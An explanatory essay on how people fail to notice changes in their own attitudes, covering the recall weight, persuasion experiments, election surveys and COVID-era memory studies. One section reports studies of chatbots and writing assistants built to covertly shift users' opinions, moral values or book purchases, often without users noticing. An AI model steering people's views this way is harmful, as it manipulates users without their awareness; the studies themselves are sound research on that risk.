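# People's blindness to changes in their own attitudes and choices

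## How would anyone know that their own attitudes had changed?

People's opinions, tastes and habits change over a lifetime, and sometimes within an afternoon, often without their noticing. When asked, they say in good faith that they have always been as they are now. Psychologists have observed this in experiments that shift people's opinions and in surveys that put the same question to the same people years apart. Doctors have seen it in patients who deny a personality change that is plain to their families.

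The Harvard Study of Adult Development recruited 268 Harvard students around 1940 and followed them into old age with questionnaires, interviews and medical examinations. At 50, one of the men declared that God was dead and said he had stopped going to church when he arrived at Harvard. But as a sophomore (a second-year student), he had reported going to Mass four times a week. According to The Atlantic's *What Makes Us Happy?* (2009), the study's director, the psychiatrist George Vaillant, later sent him this story and several like it for his approval before publication. The man wrote back, "George, you must have sent these to the wrong person."

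He had little apparent reason to lie, since Vaillant already had the file and disguised the men's names in his books. The man seems to have lost track of his earlier attitudes and values. An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, for or against, which researchers usually measure by asking for a number on a rating scale. A value is a broader and longer-lasting standard of what matters, from which many attitudes and choices follow. For example, devotion to God is a value, while a low opinion of the new chaplain is an attitude. A self-report is anything a person says about their own states, past or present, and the term also applies to a machine's statements about itself. If the man believed what he told Vaillant, he was confabulating, which means sincerely giving a false account or a false reason.

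### Two readings and a comparison

People can find out what they think of the death penalty today by asking themselves. To find out whether their view has changed, they also need to know what they thought before and compare the two. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) stressed this difference in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a much-cited review of what people can say about their own mental processes. They pointed out that people may report a new opinion correctly without knowing that it is new.

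The past attitude is harder to establish than the present one, because nobody can measure it again and only a memory or a record of it remains. People do not feel their attitudes changing, just as children do not feel themselves growing. Families track a child's height with pencil marks on a door frame, but few people keep a similar record of their opinions.

The Harvard study kept records of what its participants said over the years. Javier's (2011) *elements of happiness*, a design project that adapts the text of Vaillant's book *Aging Well*, describes a student who said in October 1941 that the war in Europe was none of America's business and who demonstrated in public against joining it. By the winter of 1966–67 he fully supported President Johnson's policies in Vietnam and condemned his own sons for protesting against them. He had completely forgotten that he had ever demonstrated himself.

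Records can be wrong too. The four Masses a week were also self-reported, by a student who may have wanted to make a good impression, and nobody checked his attendance. But a record has one large advantage over memory, and it is the main one: later opinions can't distort it. The opinions he held at 50 could have influenced what he remembered then, but not what he had reported as a sophomore.

### The recall weight

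Let *then* be a person's old attitude, *now* their present attitude, and *recalled* the old attitude as they remember it today, all measured on the same scale.

Actual change = now − then

Reported change = now − recalled

With perfect memory the two changes are equal. More often the recalled attitude lies somewhere between the old one and the new one. Write *w* for the share of that distance which memory has moved:

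recalled = then + w × (now − then)

Subtract this from *now*, and the result is

reported change = (1 − w) × actual change

The number *w* is the recall weight. It runs from 0, when the person remembers the old attitude perfectly, to 1, when the present attitude has fully replaced the old one in memory and the person reports no change, however large the change was. People tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were, so *w* tends to be above 0. Psychologists call this tendency consistency bias.

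Suppose a woman rates a plan to ban cars from the middle of her town on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly for). She gives it a 3 in spring and a 7 in autumn, when she remembers her spring answer as a 6. Her actual change is 7 − 3 = 4 points and her reported change is 7 − 6 = 1 point, so *w* is (6 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.75. She will say that she has warmed slightly to a plan she already supported, when in fact she opposed it in spring.

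The value of *w* can fall below 0 or above 1. If she had remembered a 2, *w* would be −0.25, and she would report five points of change instead of the actual four. People do sometimes exaggerate how much they have changed. If she had remembered an 8, *w* would be 1.25, and she would think that she had cooled on the plan. When there has been no actual change, *w* is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. It is also crude when the change is small, because someone who has moved by one point on a scale of whole numbers can only have a whole-number *w*.

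Averages need even more care. Suppose four people all go from 3 to 7. Three are blind to the change and remember a 7, while the fourth correctly remembers a 3. Their average recalled attitude is 6 and their average *w* is 0.75, the same as the woman's, but none of them has a blurred memory like hers. Readers can't distinguish the two situations from a published average alone.

The psychologist Michael Wolfe and his colleague Williams ran a real study much like the invented one. They had students rate a belief on a nine-point scale, read articles that agreed or disagreed with it, and rate it again. According to Grand Valley State University's *do you remember changing your mind*, students who read opposing articles moved towards the middle of the scale. When they tried to remember what they had believed two months earlier, they gave answers much closer to their current belief. These results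 would put *w* well above zero, and probably above a half.

### Ways to be wrong about "no change"

The recall weight deals only with errors of memory. A person who says "I haven't changed" can be wrong for other reasons, and the reason matters because evidence that reveals one kind of error may not reveal another.

A misremembered past is still the most commonly suspected reason that people miss changes in their own attitudes. Besides the two Harvard men, The Atlantic's article describes a woman from a parallel study of gifted Californian children. She had been a pre-medical student in college, and when she was 30 a vocational survey identified medicine as the field that suited her best. She became a housewife, and at 78 she told the study staff that she had never thought of being a doctor. Vaillant attributed lapses like the churchgoer's to repression, Freud's term for keeping painful things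 out of awareness. He may be right, but people who rebuild their memories from what they currently believe about themselves would make the same mistakes even if nothing painful were involved. Both explanations therefore fit the mismatch between the study's records and what people remember.

People can also misjudge their present attitude, so their report of a change may be false even if they remember the old attitude perfectly. Someone whose fear of snakes has dropped from 8 to 5, but who still takes it to be 8, will report no change even with a *w* of exactly zero. Nisbett and Wilson collected experiments that seem to show this. In one, by Valins and Ray, people with a phobia of snakes watched slides while listening to a faked heartbeat that they believed was their own. It sped up before each electric shock but stayed level for every picture of a snake, which suggested that snakes did not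 frighten them much. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but knew they meant nothing. Yet their answers about how frightened they were of snakes showed no sign of a change.

In most of the comparable studies that Nisbett and Wilson could find, behaviour or bodily signs changed but self-reports did not change significantly. They wrote to the investigators for the correlations between the two. Only three still had the data, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero. This is suggestive, but it depends on the assumption that walking up to a boa is a better measure of fear than saying how afraid one is. People can act more bravely without being less afraid, and a rating scale may be too blunt to pick up a small change that shows in behaviour.

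People may also remember their old attitude but never compare it with their current one. Wolfe told Interlochen Public Radio (2017) that to see a shift, people must be aware that their old view differs from their current one. His example was people who had come to support Vladimir Putin. Pollsters had not asked them whether they had supported him a few years before, and Wolfe guessed that many would have said they always had. He may be right, though that would be another failure of memory. A simpler possibility is that some would have remembered their old view correctly if prompted, but ordinary life seldom prompts them. This kind of error is hard to study because asking people for their old opinion leads them to compare it with their current one.

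Last, the speaker may know the truth and not say it. One of the Harvard men later admitted that whenever something was badly wrong, he tried to claim on the next questionnaire that all was well. Javier quotes him as saying that anyone who wanted the truth should "read the next questionnaire or the one after that". He was not confabulating, since he knew that what he wrote was false.

It can be hard for an observer to tell whether someone has forgotten something or is concealing it. In 1946, 34 percent of the Harvard men who had served in the Second World War said they had come under enemy fire, and 25 percent said they had killed an enemy. By 1988, 40 percent said they had come under fire and about 14 percent said they had killed, according to The Atlantic. Vaillant attributed both changes to memory. But a man of nearly 70 may remember killing someone and prefer not to say so. Some of the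 men had also died by 1988, so the two sets of answers may not come from exactly the same people.

A record made at the time will show if someone misremembers their earlier attitude, but it will not help if they misjudge their current one. That requires watching what they do or asking somebody who lives with them. If the only problem is that nobody compared the two answers, showing the person both ought to make the change clear to them at once, though the churchgoer looked at the file and decided that it belonged to another man. Changes that people conceal are harder to detect, and researchers have mostly tried asking again later, when the person has less reason to hide anything.

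### Reasons are cheap

People who deny having changed also tend to explain why they hold their view, and a good explanation is more persuasive than it should be. Nisbett and Wilson are usually cited for the claim that people often don't observe the causes of their own choices but infer them from general beliefs about what causes what. On this account, people identify the cause correctly when it is conspicuous and plausible and get it wrong otherwise, much as a stranger would.

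In their best-known study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by, in what was presented as a consumer survey, which pair was of the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. The experimenters discovered this by chance, after trying and failing to influence people's choices with the stockings' smell. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether it had played a part, almost everyone said no, and most looked worried, as if they had misheard the question or were talking to a lunatic.

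Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some of these people might have known about the effect and denied it to avoid looking silly. They also suggested that shoppers might have a habit of holding off on the first things they see. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, based an objection on this suggestion. If people judged the stockings one after another from left to right, position itself need not have caused the choice, and a shopper who denied that it mattered could have been telling the truth. That seems a fair point. Nisbett and Wilson describe asking about position but not about order, so their results do not settle it. A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that not knowing what set off a decision does not prove ignorance of that process.

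Nisbett and Wilson's larger theory has been hard to test. They proposed comparing people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. If people did no better than the outsiders, they presumably had no inside information. The results were inconclusive, and a review ten years later judged the original claim untestable, partly because nobody could say what "introspective access" meant. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, add that it is hard to identify confabulation in healthy people without knowing what a genuine report would look like. They approached the problem through choice blindness, in which people fail to report that the outcome presented as their own choice is one they rejected.

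Despite all this, a modest version of the claim still holds: people can give fluent and sincere reasons that are not the causes of what they did. This is only indirect evidence about attitude change, since the shoppers had not changed their minds about anything. But it removes a common reason for believing people who say their attitudes have not changed. The woman with the traffic plan can no doubt defend it well in the autumn, but her arguments would be just as good if she had held the view for twenty years, so their quality does not show whether her view has changed.

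An upload is a hypothetical working software copy of a particular person's brain. Suppose someone deliberately alters an upload and then asks whether its values are the same as before. It could sincerely say yes and still be wrong, because the alteration may also have changed the memories it would have to consult.

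## When an experiment changes someone's opinion, does the person notice?

The Harvard men had decades to forget what they once thought, and nobody knows for certain what changed their minds. In an experiment, psychologists can shorten the delay and know what caused the change. They record people's opinions on a question, deliberately change those opinions a week or more later, and then ask each person what their original opinion was. A control group, whose opinions they leave alone, shows how much people would have forgotten anyway.

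### Essays against student control

Bem and McConnell reported an early and influential experiment on this question in *Testing the self-perception explanation of dissonance phenomena* (1970). Their students first marked on a 60-point scale how much control students should have over the university's courses, and they generally favoured student control. A week later the experimenters got them to write an essay arguing against it, while leaving them feeling that they had chosen to do so. That feeling matters because, as Nisbett and Wilson explain, people who write such an essay under orders or for a large payment keep their old opinion, while people who think they wrote it freely usually move towards what they wrote.

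After the essay, some of the students marked their current opinion, while others tried to reproduce the mark they had made the week before. The students knew that the experimenters could check their answers against the originals.

*The Totalitarian Ego* (Greenwald, 1980), a review of how people rewrite their own histories, reports that the opinions of students who thought they had chosen to write moved towards the essay by about 10 points on average. Recalled opinions were also wrong by about 10 points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a recall weight, *w*, of about 1, or full replacement, meaning that students asked for their earlier opinions gave their current ones. Different students supplied the two averages, so the match cannot have come from students making the same mark twice.

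Ordinary forgetting can't account for this, because the control students had no difficulty reporting what they had said a week before, according to Nisbett and Wilson. Greenwald adds that the essay writers usually had no idea their opinion had changed.

The students may have been hiding the change, since it is embarrassing to argue oneself out of an opinion in half an hour and they might have preferred to look consistent. The warning that answers could be checked makes this less likely, though it does not rule it out. The experimenters had the original sheets, so a false account of an earlier opinion was the one lie they could easily catch. The students who were asked to recall their old opinions also had not just marked new ones, so they had no recent answer to match.

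Greenwald credits Wixon and Laird with confirming the result, in an experiment about reminders. Two earlier teams had reminded essay writers of their original opinion. In one study the writers changed their opinion anyway, and in the other they did not. *Awareness and attitude change in the forced-compliance paradigm* (Wixon and Laird, 1976), a study of 45 undergraduates, traced the difference to timing. Students who saw their old opinion before they had worked out what they now thought did not change at all. Students who had already worked out their present opinion changed significantly, and a reminder at that point did not undo the change. The sample was small for a study with several conditions. If the finding is right, though, opinions changed only when students did not have their old opinion in mind while working out the new one, which would make the change hard to notice.

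### A planted arguer

Goethals and Reckman (1973), in *The perception of consistency in attitudes*, tried to change people's opinions through conversation, which is closer to ordinary life than essay writing. The topic was busing, a hotly disputed policy at the time, which sent American children to schools outside their own neighbourhoods so that black and white pupils would be taught together.

High school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing. One to two weeks later, the researchers telephoned and invited them to a group discussion. Each group contained three students who, according to their earlier answers, were all for busing or all against it. The fourth member was a student working for the experimenters, whose job was to argue against the other three using persuasive points prepared in advance. Afterwards everyone gave an opinion on busing again, on a different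 type of scale, and then tried to recall their original answer. As in Bem and McConnell's experiment, the researchers told the students that they had the original forms and would check.

By Nisbett and Wilson's account, the planted student made the opponents of busing much more moderate and brought most of its supporters over to the other side. Control students remembered their original opinions accurately, but students who had been through the discussion misremembered theirs. Those who had started out against busing recalled being much friendlier to it than they had been, and those who had started out in favour recalled, on average, having been against it. The original supporters remembered being more hostile to busing than the original opponents did.

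The average supporter misremembered which side they had been on, which is a larger error than misremembering how strongly they had felt. The passage of time does not easily explain this error, because the control students did not make it.

Goethals and Reckman also describe watching students listen carefully, begin to nod, and come round to the planted student's view without any sign of remembering their original one. When the researchers explained the experiment at the end, most of the students said the discussion had made them more aware of the issues or given them more support for what they already thought. "No subject reported that the discussion had had any effect" on their position, the researchers wrote.

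That last observation needs caution because it comes from conversations with teenagers who had just lost an argument to someone their own age, and some may not have wanted to admit it. Members of a group also influence one another, so three students who changed their minds together are weaker evidence than three who did so alone. The recall figures are better evidence than the conversations because the students expected someone to check their answers.

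### Two texts about spanking

Both of these experiments are more than 50 years old. The best modern source with full figures is *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018), the study of students and articles from the previous section. The topic was whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. As Wolfe and Williams point out, this is a belief and not an attitude, because someone can think that spanking works and wish it didn't, but the question of whether people remember their earlier view is the same for both.

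Wolfe and Williams asked people to report their earlier opinion rather than whether it had changed, because other researchers had found that answers to the second question matched the measured changes poorly. In several studies, people read evidence on both sides of a controversial issue and then said that their opinion had hardened, but their ratings before and after generally showed no hardening.

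At the start of the term, students rated their belief from 1 (complete disbelief) to 9 (complete belief), with 5 for "unsure". Only those who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9 were invited to the experiment. In Experiment 1, 128 of them came to the laboratory 7 to 11 weeks later and read a text of about 1,900 words presenting research on one side of the question, which for half of them was their own side. After a break and some tests of memory and comprehension, they rated their belief again on a sheet of paper. The experimenter took the sheet away, then gave them another and asked them to circle the number they had given at the start of the term. Experiment 2 repeated this with 117 new students, who could underline and take notes as if they were studying for an exam.

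Wolfe and Williams reversed the scores of the believers, so that everyone's original answer fell between 1 and 3 and a higher number always means a move away from it. The averages, with the recall weight worked out from them, are these:

| Group | Then | Now | Recalled | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 0.75 |
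| Experiment 1, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 1.00 |
| Experiment 2, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For the first row, the ratio is (3.58 − 2.23) / (4.02 − 2.23) = 1.35 / 1.79, or about 0.75. The second experiment gives almost the same ratio. In both, students' views moved by about 1.8 points on average, but they reported a move of less than half a point. They had become much less sure of their view, though the average stayed on the original side of 5, and they seem to have thought they had never been very sure of it.

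In the agreeing-text rows, students read a text that supported what they already believed, yet they too drifted towards the middle and "remembered" the milder view. This is probably because of how Wolfe and Williams chose them. Suppose a student's usual view is a 3, but she felt strongly on the day of the first survey and marked a 2. Had she marked a 4 that day, she would not have been invited. Two months later she marks a 3, and when asked what she said before, she answers 3 again, which is her usual view. She is recorded as having changed by a point without noticing. Statisticians call this kind of shift regression to the mean, and it affects any group that researchers select for its extreme scores.

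The drift seen in the agreeing-text group must have affected the students who read the opposing text as well, so part of their apparent blindness is drift. The agreeing-text group shows roughly how large that part is. In Experiment 1, its present and recalled opinions both drifted by 0.42. Subtracting 0.42 from both shifts in the opposing-text group leaves 0.93 / 1.37, so *w* falls to 0.68. In Experiment 2, the drifts were 0.32 and 0.42, and the same subtraction leaves 0.88 / 1.42, or 0.62.

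This correction may be too small, because reading a text on their own side probably pushed some people further towards the extreme and so hid some of the regression. But regression would have to account for about 0.9 of a point, around twice what the agreeing-text group showed, to bring *w* below a half. The main finding therefore holds, though it is weaker than the raw averages suggest. People who read a persuasive text on the other side reported perhaps a third of the change it had produced in them.

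The spread of the answers also suggests that regression was not the only cause. All the original answers lay within two points of one another, and among the students who read the opposing text in Experiment 1, their standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 0.92. The standard deviation of these students' recalled answers was 1.93, close to the 2.04 for their current opinions. Many of them must have recalled an answer well outside the original range.

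Wolfe and Williams also found that the students whose beliefs changed most misremembered their earlier beliefs most. This would be expected if people infer their old belief from their new one, but part of the link is arithmetic, because belief change and memory error are both calculated by subtracting the same first answer. Understanding the text did not seem to help, since students who recognised more of its sentences, or could list more of its evidence, were no better at recalling what they used to believe. However, with about 60 students reading each kind of text, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

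### Asking in a different order

When students state their present opinion first, as they did in the busing and spanking experiments, their errors in reporting their earlier opinion may have a simpler explanation than forgetting. A student who has just written down a 4 as her present belief may remember perfectly well that she once said 2 but not want to admit it, and so write 4 or 3 for the past.

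Students in Wolfe's group tested whether people adjust their recalled belief to fit the new one they have just stated. In *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs* (Hessler, Simon and colleagues, 2014), participants read a text opposing their view on a new topic, whether violence on television causes real violence. One group then followed the usual order, stating its present belief before recalling the old one. The other group recalled the old belief first, so it should have been more accurate if such adjustment caused the errors. In the usual order, the average change was 2.51 points and the recall error was 1.47, so *w* (error divided by change) was about 0.59. In the group that recalled first, the figures were 2.73 and 1.98, and *w* was about 0.73. That group did worse, although the difference between the groups was not significant.

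A third group heard their old answer from an experimenter, face to face, before stating their present belief. They reported a change of only 1.72 points. Hessler and colleagues think these people wanted to appear consistent, but admit that the old answer may simply have been information they found hard to ignore. The result fits Wixon and Laird's finding about early reminders. It also makes a record of old opinions awkward to use as a cure for blindness, because people who see their old opinion first may report a different new one.

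In the same report, the students also rated topics they had read nothing about, such as the effect of social media on relationships. Their answers on these topics differed from the first survey by about one point on average. Hessler and colleagues seem to have counted differences in either direction, so this is mostly the normal variation in people's answers on a nine-point scale. If one person's answer shifts by one point and they don't notice, there was probably no real change of opinion to notice.

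### Chatbots and writing assistants

Software can now do what the planted student did, and with thousands of people at once. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The study closely resembles Bem and McConnell's essay experiment, except that the writers had not agreed to argue for anything.

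It is harder to establish whether people notice this kind of influence, and researchers have tested it in different ways. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) relies on an indirect measure. Participants talked to one chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements and to a control chatbot, then rated how much they liked each and how convincing it was. The paper reports no significant difference in either rating and concludes that participants were unaware of the influence. That conclusion goes too far, because with 53 people the study could easily have missed a real difference in liking, and because people can find two speakers equally likeable and convincing while knowing that one of them has been trying to influence them.

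Interviews get closer to the experience of being influenced. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers showed 19 people replays of their own sessions with an opinionated writing assistant and asked them to talk through what they had been thinking. The replays let people describe what they did without relying on memory alone. But they can only give their own account of why they did it, and that may be as unreliable as the shoppers' explanations for choosing their stockings.

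More directly, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) asked people who had chosen a book whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards what. Some had chosen with the help of a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. Participants could also keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they decided twice, before and after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been trying to do. When the chatbot had actively persuaded them, about 5 percentage points fewer kept the book the second time. When sponsored books had merely appeared in search results, the drop was 1.2 points and not significant. People who had already recognised what the chatbot was doing would have learned nothing new from the explanation, so at least one in twenty had probably not allowed for the steering, unless they were just trying to please the experimenters.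 However, this concerns a choice of book, and a person can regret a purchase without having changed an opinion.

In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants were told in advance that a chatbot's purpose was to persuade them about a policy. Afterwards, they were more aware of the attempt to persuade them than participants who hadn't been told, and they had been persuaded less. They argued back more in their own minds, by about half a point, and rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 on a seven-point scale. They also wrote slightly more messages, so they didn't avoid persuasion by leaving early.

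People can notice an attempt to persuade them without noticing that it succeeded. Someone might correctly say that a chatbot tried to change her mind but wrongly say that it failed. Many of Goethals and Reckman's students must have noticed that one member of the group kept arguing with them. To find out whether people know if a chatbot has changed their opinions, researchers would have to record those opinions before the conversation and, as Bem and McConnell did, ask people afterwards to recall them, which would add one question to the survey.

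### Students with little at stake

The experiments that did ask for the original opinion all used school or university students, and the samples were often small. The reminder study had 45 students, and each of the spanking experiments had about 60 readers of the opposing text. Wolfe and Williams's two experiments had consistent results, which is reassuring, but the same laboratory ran both with the same texts.

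The topics are a bigger worry. Wolfe and Williams picked spanking because they expected undergraduates, nearly all of them childless, to have no firm commitment on it and to know little of the research. Jarrett (2017), in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, a report for the British Psychological Society, warns that the results might be different for deeply held beliefs. Jarrett's description of the students' beliefs as mostly moderate is not quite right, since everyone had marked a number near one end of the scale. But it is easy to mark a 2 on a question one has barely thought about. Wolfe and Williams suggest that some students may have made up their first answer while filling in the survey. Those students would have had little to remember two months later, and their errors would be weak evidence of how people lose track of a conviction.

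Goethals and Reckman's busing experiment is the best reply to this objection, because busing was an important public issue and the students still misremembered which side they had been on. Greenwald noted, though, that they did not compare busing with a less important issue, so their experiment cannot show whether importance makes any difference. It is also unclear how much busing mattered to these teenagers, since most of those who supported it changed sides after one discussion.

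In an hour-long experiment, researchers can only study opinions that an hour can change, and those are likely to be the ones people hold most loosely. To see what happens to long-held opinions, researchers have had to ask people a question, wait several years, and ask it again.

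## How well do people remember the opinions they held years ago?

In 1965 the political scientist M. Kent Jennings and his colleagues interviewed 1,669 students in their last year at 97 American high schools, along with one or both of each student's parents. They interviewed both generations again in 1973 and 1982. In 1982 they asked people for their current views on issues such as equality for women, and also asked them to recall the answers they had given nine years earlier.

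*Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (Gregory Markus, 1986) compared people's memories of their 1973 political opinions with the answers they gave in 1973 and 1982. On specific issues, their memories matched their 1982 answers much more closely than their 1973 answers. This was not true of their memories of where they stood overall between liberal and conservative.

Many of these answers may never have been convictions. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) recount that Philip Converse, a pioneer of research on public opinion, found that people's responses to some survey questions varied almost randomly over time, and called these responses "non-attitudes". Like the students who may have made up a view on spanking while filling in the survey, people who gave such answers had no real change of mind to notice.

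### A presidential election in three surveys

American presidential elections give voters a reason to revise their opinions of the candidates. Each party chooses its candidate through months of primary elections, in which people attack politicians they may have to vote for in November. In *From Primary to Presidency*, Grady, Ditto and colleagues (2023) followed 602 American adults through the 2016 election to see how they remembered their earlier feelings. The participants were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

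In May 2016, participants rated Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders on a slider from 0 (completely unfavourable) to 100 (completely favourable). Just before the November election, 414 of them rated the candidates again and then tried to reproduce their May ratings. In January 2017, 329 did the same for their pre-election ratings.

Democrats who had wanted someone other than Clinton gave her an average rating of 42.05 in May and 50.55 in the autumn. They remembered their May rating as 46.92. The recall weight *w* is (46.92 − 42.05) / (50.55 − 42.05) = 4.87 / 8.50, or about 0.57. These Democrats had warmed to their party's candidate, and the May rating they remembered was a little over halfway between their actual May rating and their autumn rating.

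Averages hide people who moved in opposite directions, so Grady and colleagues also compared each person's own ratings. The formula for the recall weight can be rearranged to make this easier:

recalled = (1 − w) × then + w × now

A regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others, can estimate how much the old attitude and the present one each contribute to the remembered attitude. For Clinton, the old rating had a weight of 0.36 and the present rating a weight of 0.54. The weights add up to 0.90 rather than 1 because real memories contain other errors too, and the present rating's share of that total is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.60. For all four candidates, the present rating predicted people's memory of their old rating better than the old rating itself did.

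The true share is probably somewhat lower. People gave their present rating and their recalled rating in the same sitting and on the same kind of slider. If someone had just watched a bad debate, her mood could have lowered both ratings, and this would appear in the regression as memory following attitude. Grady and colleagues admit that the first answer may have anchored the second, but argue that a person who repeats a 70 evidently believes that nothing has changed. The person may also have just put the slider back where it had been. In the television-violence experiment, students who recalled their old belief first did no better, which suggests that question order isn't the whole explanation, but that experiment tested a different kind of opinion.

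Participants were much better at remembering which candidate they had supported. Of the Democrats who had backed someone other than Clinton in May, 9 percent wrongly remembered in the autumn that they had backed her. Of those who had backed Clinton, 10 percent wrongly remembered backing someone else. If people were changing their memories to match the eventual nominee, the first mistake should have been more common than the second. It was more common among Republicans, where 25 percent of those who had preferred another candidate remembered preferring Trump, while 13 percent of Trump's early supporters remembered preferring someone else. But there were only 111 Republicans, and the difference was not significant.

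This is more accurate than the recall of the busing students, who forgot which side they had been on. Supporting a candidate may be easier to remember because people act on it, for example by arguing with relatives or putting a sign on the lawn. Few people do anything that would remind them they once rated their feelings toward Hillary Clinton at 42 out of 100.

### "I feel the same way now as then"

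In the January survey, Grady and colleagues explained that present attitudes can distort memories of past ones, and asked participants to write whether this might have happened to them. Participants acknowledged the possibility in only 24 percent of 326 answers. One wrote, "I feel the same way now as then", although their attitude toward either Trump or Clinton had shifted by more than 30 points between May and the autumn.

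Not all of the other 76 percent had missed a change. Some people's ratings had hardly moved, so they were right to say that they felt the same. The coders also counted an answer as a "no" if it did not mention memory, though the person may only have misread the question. They counted "I have no idea" as a "yes", so the 24 percent also includes people who had noticed nothing.

People's confidence in their memories did not indicate accuracy. The surer they were that they had recalled their May ratings correctly, the more closely those memories followed their current ratings, perhaps because a remembered attitude feels right when it matches the one a person has now. People who admitted that their memory might be biased showed less bias in recalling their May ratings, which Grady and colleagues take as a reason to study how to make people more aware of the bias. However, the same people showed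 no such advantage in recalling their pre-election ratings, so the evidence that awareness reduces bias is weak.

### Remembering how work was going

Stroom (2025), in *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, studied memory for experiences rather than for attitudes such as ratings of a politician. The study asked 772 Dutch employees who worked from home during the COVID-19 pandemic how productive they had been, how stressed they had felt, and how they had got on with colleagues. They first answered the questionnaire in June 2020. In November or December they answered it twice more, once about the present and once from memory about June.

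On each of the five measures, most people's recalled score was closer to their present score than to the one they were trying to remember. The proportion ranged from 60 percent for satisfaction with life outside work to 81 percent for their productivity as judged by others. Stroom excluded people whose scores made it impossible to tell which was closer.

Stroom also ran regressions like those of Grady and colleagues, with a similar gap of around five or six months between surveys. The table compares the results. The last column shows the present answer's weight as a share of the two weights combined, which is a rough estimate of *w*.

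| Remembered rating | Weight of past answer | Weight of present answer | Estimated *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Clinton | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Sanders | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Cruz | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Own productivity | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Relations with colleagues | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Life outside work | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Stress and irritability | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
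| Productivity as judged by others | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The first four rows come from Grady and colleagues and the other five from Stroom. Every estimate is above one half. Most of the estimates for experiences are higher than those for attitudes, but the two studies differed in too many ways to conclude that experiences are harder to remember.

The stress results show that a memory can follow the present and still exaggerate a change. The median stress score did not differ significantly between June (3.71) and November (3.64). But in November people remembered their June stress as 3.43, which implied that it had risen since then. Stroom describes this as a remembered improvement, but a higher score on a stress scale would normally mean more stress. As a group, people did not significantly overestimate or underestimate their own earlier productivity, although Stroom's summary says that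 they underestimated all five scores.

Stroom concludes that remembered trends can be trusted even when the remembered levels are wrong. If someone remembers both March and June as a point worse than they were, the errors cancel and the remembered change is right. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody had surveyed these workers in March. Stroom could only compare how they remembered March when asked in June with how they remembered it when asked in November, so the trends might be consistent and still be wrong. The errors also don't cancel when someone compares a remembered score with a present one, which is what people do when they say whether they have changed.

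### Vaccinated and unvaccinated memories

The pandemic also divided people into two camps, each with a decision to defend. In *Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased*, Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two camps remembered the same period differently, using four studies with 10,776 participants in 11 countries. Three studies, with 5,655 participants in Germany and Austria, compared people's memories with their own earlier answers. The fourth asked people in ten countries to guess what their compatriots had thought in 2020, so it provides little evidence of how well people remember their own opinions.

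The questions covered beliefs (how likely one is to be infected), attitudes (trust in the government), behaviour (wearing a mask) and something closer to an experience (satisfaction with life). People's memories of their life satisfaction depended almost entirely on how satisfied they were at the time of recall.

In the first study, 1,644 German adults answered a survey in 2020 or early 2021 and again in late 2022. On average, vaccinated people remembered rating their chance of infection at 4.30 on a seven-point scale, but they had actually rated it at 3.68. The more strongly they identified with being vaccinated, for example by agreeing that they were proud of it, the more they overestimated their earlier rating. Among unvaccinated people, those who identified strongly with being unvaccinated remembered lower ratings than those who did not.

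The second study found a similar split among 3,105 Germans and Austrians. Vaccinated people overestimated how risky they had thought the virus was and how carefully they had avoided other people. Unvaccinated people underestimated how much they had trusted the government and scientists. Both groups' errors made their decisions about the vaccine look sensible from the start.

The recall weight can't fully describe this. Sprengholz and colleagues used a more general formula:

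recalled = d + a × then + b × now

Here *a* and *b* are how strongly people's past and present opinions affect what they remember, and *d* is a shift in one direction that occurs whatever they think now. If *d* is 0 and *a* and *b* add up to 1, this is the earlier formula with *w* equal to *b*. If *d* is above zero, a vaccinated woman who gave the same rating in 2020 and 2022 may still remember having been more worried than she was.

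Sprengholz and colleagues measured how strongly people identified with their vaccination status at the same time as they measured recall, so identity may have distorted memory, or memory may have shaped identity. For example, someone who remembers having been terrified of the virus has a good reason to be proud of being vaccinated.

### Do payments and warnings help?

In their second study, Sprengholz and colleagues tried two ways to improve people's recall. They told one group that more accurate answers would earn more entries in a draw for 100 euros, and they told another group about other people's errors. Neither group remembered significantly better than people who were told neither. The results were too imprecise to rule out an effect, but they showed no sign of a large one.

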